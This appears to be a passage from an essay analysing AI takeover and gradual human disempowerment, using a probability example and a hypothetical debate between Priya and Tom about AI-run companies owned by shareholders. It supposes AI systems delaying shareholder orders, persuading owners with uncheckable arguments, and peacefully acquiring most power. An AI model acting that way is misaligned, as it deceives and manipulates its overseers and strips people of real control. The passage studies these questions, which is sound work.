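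Adding separate estimates for AI takeover and gradual disempowerment double-counts the cases where both happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems seize power and an 8% chance that humans gradually lose it, and both figures include a 5% chance that both happen because the gradual loss makes a seizure easier. The chance of at least one is then 10 + 8 − 5 = 13%, not 18%. Two people who agreed on these figures could still argue about whether to call the shared 5% gradual disempowerment or takeover, but they would have no reason to expect different outcomes.

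They might disagree morally, though. A seizure of power clearly wrongs the people who lose it. If AI systems acquire the same power through lawful work, it's less clear who, if anyone, has wronged them, so some people would find the result easier to accept.

### Whether rich owners of AI are disempowered

Imagine that everyone owns shares in the companies that run AI systems, and people are ten times as rich as today. AI systems manage the companies and draft the laws. Priya says humans have been disempowered. Tom says people who own the whole economy can't be powerless.

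If Priya and Tom stopped using the word "disempowered", they might find that they agree about everything. Both might think that people can buy nearly anything they want, but that a shareholder vote would change nothing important because no shareholder understands what the companies do. In that case, Priya was talking about influence and Tom about wealth. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own name, which here could be "effective influence" and "purchasing power".

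But Tom might think the vote would work. If the shareholders ordered the companies to stop building data centres and turn the land into parks, Tom expects the AI systems to do it, while Priya expects them to delay, or to talk the shareholders out of it with arguments nobody can check. Here they disagree about what AI systems would do. As with the single ruler, people could test this by giving the systems orders they had reason to resist.

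Tom might also accept Priya's prediction and not mind. He might think that people who live long, comfortable lives don't need to decide what happens to the rest of the galaxy. Greenblatt expects people to disagree about this too, since in some futures where AI systems peacefully acquire most power, everyone alive today could still live a full life with plenty of resources. Priya might reply that people should be able to change their minds about how society works, even if they never do. Priya and Tom would still disagree if they dropped the word "disempowered", because they could ask instead whether people should accept such a future.

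If only a thousand people owned the companies, those owners might be able to give the AI systems orders that worked, while everyone else got rich on whatever the owners chose to give them. Priya and Tom would then also have to say which humans they meant before they could tell whether they disagreed.
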